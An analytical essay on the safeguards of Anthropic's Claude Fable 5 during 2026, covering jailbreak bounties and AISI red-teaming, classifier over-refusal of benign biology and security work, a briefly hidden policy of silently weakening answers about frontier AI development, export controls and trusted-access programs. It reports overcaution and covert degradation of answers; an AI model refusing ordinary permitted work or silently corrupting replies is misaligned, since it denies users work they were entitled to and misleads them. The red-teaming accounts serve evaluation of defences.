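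The bounties are weaker evidence. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours of similar effort. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface, as real attackers could. The private contest adds almost no evidence. At the public rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes, so a result of zero was very likely even if Fable 5 was no harder to break than the substitute.

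One outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. AISI used its own attack and got answers to single harmful questions within hours. Both results can be right, because a company can train a classifier on published attacks but not on attacks that don't exist yet.

Anthropic's stated aim was for the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and AISI's findings fit that aim. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned against using those times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

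SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic also reviewed real usage in the days after launch and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. A review of a few days can detect only fast and fairly obvious misuse.

### What the blocks interrupted

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, was among the first to describe false positives in his own work. He told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine tasks, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Such work investigates a break-in after it has happened and seems unlikely to help an intruder.

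Even people at Anthropic acknowledged that the settings were strict. Dianne Penn, a head of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer who complained that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Users also reported sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, perhaps partly because the classifiers take a long time to recognise some tasks. In a test of 410 attempts to write attacks on Google's Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407, but only after 27 turns on average. A classifier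 that waits for more evidence should make fewer mistakes at the start of a conversation, but the user loses more finished work when it does wrongly stop a session.

Complaints alone can't show how common the problem was, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had hardly triggered the classifiers when he wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Organisations that test models supplied more systematic evidence, because they ran fixed sets of questions and could count the interruptions.

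### The evaluators who couldn't test the model

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes four organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5. Vals AI reported that the model refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified test because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

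Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that accepted answers from Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall index was 75.14% in the first set and 74.92% in the second. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th. On about 38% of those questions, the correct answer came only from Opus 4.8. The guardrails therefore made little difference to a typical customer of Vals AI, but they removed much of a scientist's reason to use Fable 5.

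On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the guardrails brought in Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not account for the whole gap. The combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%, but on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, the two models scored within about a point of each other.

These organisations had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered, even though Anthropic showed the switch to ordinary users of its apps. A buyer comparing products would want the whole system's score, including refusals and fallbacks. A regulator who needs to know what the model could do if misused would want the score without guardrails. In June no independent organisation could publish that score, because Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available. AISI had access to early versions, but Anthropic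 published AISI's findings in its own document.

### Answers weakened without notice

The first version of the system card described another guardrail, for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It planned to do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

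Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. After the criticism began, it explained why it had kept the guardrail secret. It said people can probe a visible guardrail until they find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one, it said, can cover a narrower set of requests, which allowed the company to release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (Willison reproduces the statement). This argument has some merit, because attackers in Anthropic's 2025 challenge learned immediately whether each attempt had worked, and a guardrail that gives no signal doesn't provide that feedback.

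But the low estimate is an average over all users. If the affected organisations sent an ordinary amount of traffic, 0.03% of all requests would make up at least 30% of theirs. If they sent ten times as much as others, which is plausible for AI companies, the share would still be about 3%.

The more serious objection concerned people who wouldn't know they were affected. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement two training methods, and the guardrail weakens the code for one of them. That method then performs worse in the experiment, and the researcher may abandon it or publish a false result. If Fable 5 had refused instead, the researcher would have lost an afternoon. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Hidden errors would also have been nearly impossible to correct, because users can't report a false positive they never notice. Anthropic's claim that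 there were very few false positives therefore rested on its own tests.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from people who agree on little else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about the policy's effect on people who build AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

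Anthropic backed down about a day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and security. On 11 June it rewrote the passage in the system card. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This follows from its earlier reasoning that a visible guardrail has to catch a wider range of requests to withstand probing.

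Anthropic kept the restriction and, in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), added a national-security reason, that rivals of the United States could use Claude to get more out of their own chips. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to refuse to help competitors, whether for safety or business reasons, but considers the secrecy a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic continued to use its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's use, so the guardrail would widen its lead without stopping the frontier from advancing. Telling users about the restriction doesn't answer this objection. If the aim is to slow down dangerous AI development, exempting the company with the strongest model is a large gap.

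### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weakest.

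If anyone could get the same demonstration from a model they can download, letting this request through adds almost no risk, and a guardrail that blocks it does more harm than good if it inconveniences anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and Amazon could check the comparison. The government may have feared that a method that worked on easy requests could be extended to dangerous ones. Anthropic replied that the method worked only within the safety margin and exposed nothing unique to its strongest models.

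Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, thought the government had wanted to block the models for everyone, including Americans, and had used export controls because they were the legal tool available. He compared the order to the 1990s US restrictions on exporting encryption, which the Clinton administration later relaxed. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter arguing that the order would slow down the people who find and fix flaws before criminals can use them.

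Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, illustrates the loss with Mozilla, whose engineers used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which they then fixed. The example supports giving defenders access to Mythos models, but it is much weaker evidence about Fable 5, whose guardrails would have passed most such work to Opus 4.8 anyway.

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement. By the company's account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

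The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier was probably not worthwhile if judged only by the technique in Amazon's report, since it interrupted programmers to block something that weaker models provided. But Anthropic's alternative may have been a longer suspension, which would have hurt every user. Developers can therefore make a guardrail stricter for reasons that have little to do with how much harm it prevents.

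Anthropic said afterwards that the industry lacked a common way to rate jailbreaks, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Besides effort and availability, the draft's criteria include how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on both. The scale could prevent another overreaction, provided someone other than the affected company does the scoring.

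### Biology after 7 August

For its first two months, Fable 5 treated questions about blood tests much like questions about pathogens. On 7 August, Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier. In the company's tests across its products, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

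Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It is unclear which of the new rules applies to the pharmacology student's question about snake venom, because it is both a biology lesson and a toxicology question.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement had applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. The two statements agree only if nearly all of the earlier fallbacks came from elementary and medical questions. If those questions caused 60% of the fallbacks and the rest stayed the same, an 85% cut in them would reduce the total by 51%. Neither statement implies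 that a virologist would see 85% fewer interruptions.

The new fallback model, Opus 5, is stronger than Opus 4.8, so a harmless user whose question triggered the classifier lost less in August than in June, but a malicious user also got a better answer. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 couldn't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. This is surely true, but Opus 5 was closer to Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 had been.

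### Finding flaws becomes acceptable

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms. The release announcement says the new security safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", but later describes the result as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two claims aren't equivalent, because an intervention can be a correct block.

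Part of the fall came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may search software for vulnerabilities, although it still may not write attacks that exploit them. If Fable 5 had intervened 100 times, and 50 of those cases involved searching for vulnerabilities, permitting that work would leave 50 interventions. The classifier would then have to avoid only ten more, or 20% of the remainder, to reach the advertised 60% fall. The real proportions are unknown, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

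The new rule sits oddly beside the events of June, when the government took the model away from everyone after a report that it could be made to find vulnerabilities. By September any customer could ask it to. Anthropic's own tests in the June system card offer a good reason for drawing the line where it did. They compare Mythos 5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8, the model that answered security requests after a fallback:

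| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of success lost in a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |
| Find a new flaw that crashes a program | 80.0% | 61.5% | 23% |
| Use a new flaw to write to a program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 44% |
| Write a complete working attack on parts of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes little of the ability to find flaws but most of the ability to exploit them. Blocking the search for vulnerabilities therefore denied attackers less than it seemed to, and inconvenienced every programmer who wanted to check their own code. In practice, a fallback can remove more ability than the table suggests, because Opus 4.8 has guardrails too. When SpaceXAI tested Opus 4.8 with those guardrails on, the model solved none of the tasks in the first row.

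Fable 5.1 continued to redirect requests to write attacks, carry out penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a company's defences) or look for flaws in programs without their source code. Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. It expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch, but more than Opus 5 produced.

The release also includes a rare direct measurement of how much guardrails reduce a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. The guardrails apparently prevent general users from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete, even though Opus models took over the interrupted work. Some of the gap could be chance,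 but this is a better estimate than any comparison between different models. Anthropic could publish the same pair of scores for biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division as before, with strong security and biology safeguards on Fable and a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos, for approved organisations. Many queries in the two fields still go to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. By then the company was directing professionals who needed the blocked abilities to apply for access to Mythos.

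### Who gets trusted access

In June, Mythos 5 was available only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect widely used software and infrastructure. Members got the model without its security guardrails. The programme had recently added about 150 members. Anthropic didn't publish the list, but SecurityWeek found that companies such as Dragos, Tenable and Hitachi had announced their own membership. Anthropic also planned to offer biology researchers, a small number at first, a version without the biology and chemistry guardrails but with the security guardrails still in place.

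Anthropic also has two schemes that professionals can apply to join. The Cyber Verification Program, which predates Fable 5, gives security professionals lighter guardrails for defensive work. When Fable 5.1 came out, the program covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic intended to add Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a Mythos model with guardrails suited to research and drug development, and leaves all other restrictions in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. In November Anthropic expanded both schemes and invited organisations to apply.

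OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking abilities. According to Axios, it gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model completed almost none of a set of security tasks without such access and nearly all of them with it.

Trusted access means a company doesn't have to loosen the classifier for everyone, but it first helps people who have an employer, a recognised purpose and a base in an eligible country. In September a hospital researcher in Nairobi couldn't use Mythos 5.1, however careful the hospital was. A retired engineer who looks for flaws in free software, or a small company without a security department, may be just as harmless as a Glasswing member but have no evidence of that to show a reviewer. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is open to vetted individuals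 as well as organisations, so some of these people might eventually qualify.

Checking identity also doesn't show what the work is for. All five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report involved scientists, at least some of whom had institutional backing. A reviewer who checked only their profession would probably have let them in. The rule about countries would have kept them out, but it would also keep out many thousands of biologists whose research nobody objects to.

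With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced an alternative to storing large customers' data for 30 days. Under the new system, these customers would keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention at all. This meets a reasonable demand for privacy, and a bank, for example, is unlikely to be running a weapons programme. But for eligible customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up a safeguard it had required for everyone three months earlier.

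### Was it right to launch early?

Anthropic's argument for launching early is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, so the early launch gave users about 40 extra days with the model. Programmers, lawyers and analysts could use nearly all of its abilities in that time. The early launch made little difference to biologists, who could have used Opus 4.8 either way.

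This is a good argument if misuse could be catastrophic and a fallback is available. A company can also loosen a strict guardrail later, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon. Anthropic loosened the biology guardrail within about two months, though it had set no date for doing so.

The argument is weaker for people who built something on the model. A developer whose product received refusals, or an engineer whose session stopped after two hours, would have been better off with a model that behaved predictably from the start. Anthropic also advertised scores for Fable 5 that scientists couldn't reach in their own field. It disclosed the fallbacks, but a chemist who saw the best science score on a chart could easily miss that an older model had supplied many of the answers.

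The case for speed doesn't justify the hidden weakening either. Anthropic defended both the visible fallback and the hidden weakening by arguing that an imperfect guardrail now was better than a delay. With a visible fallback, the haste causes interruptions that users can see, report and work around. The hidden version would have saved Anthropic time by exposing users to errors they couldn't detect. That difference seems decisive to me, and the company accepted it within a day or so.

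Critics who wanted a narrower biology classifier from the beginning have a harder case to prove. Anthropic agreed that there were many absurd refusals, but a narrower classifier may not have been possible in June, because the August version depended on weeks of rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining. Raising the June classifier's threshold would have let more dangerous requests through. The critics' complaint about preparation is stronger, because Anthropic had been planning a general release since April but doubled the number of people working on these safeguards only in the month before launch.

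One company's history isn't enough to decide how others should behave. The US government has not suspended most models, and few companies have a second model as capable as Opus to fall back on. Anthropic also changed the classifiers, the rules, the fallback model for biology and Fable itself between June and September, so nobody can attribute a change in complaints or misuse to any one of them.

The largest gap concerns harmful requests that the classifiers miss. Suppose that the June biology classifier caught 99% of harmful requests and the August one catches 95%. Five times as many would now get through, yet users would notice only that the model had become more helpful. Anthropic's misuse report can't show whether this happened, because its investigations ended in August, when the looser biology rules had barely taken effect. The company could fill much of this gap without revealing anything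 dangerous by keeping one secret set of harmful and harmless requests, letting AISI or its American counterpart run every new version of the classifier on it, and publishing both error rates each time.
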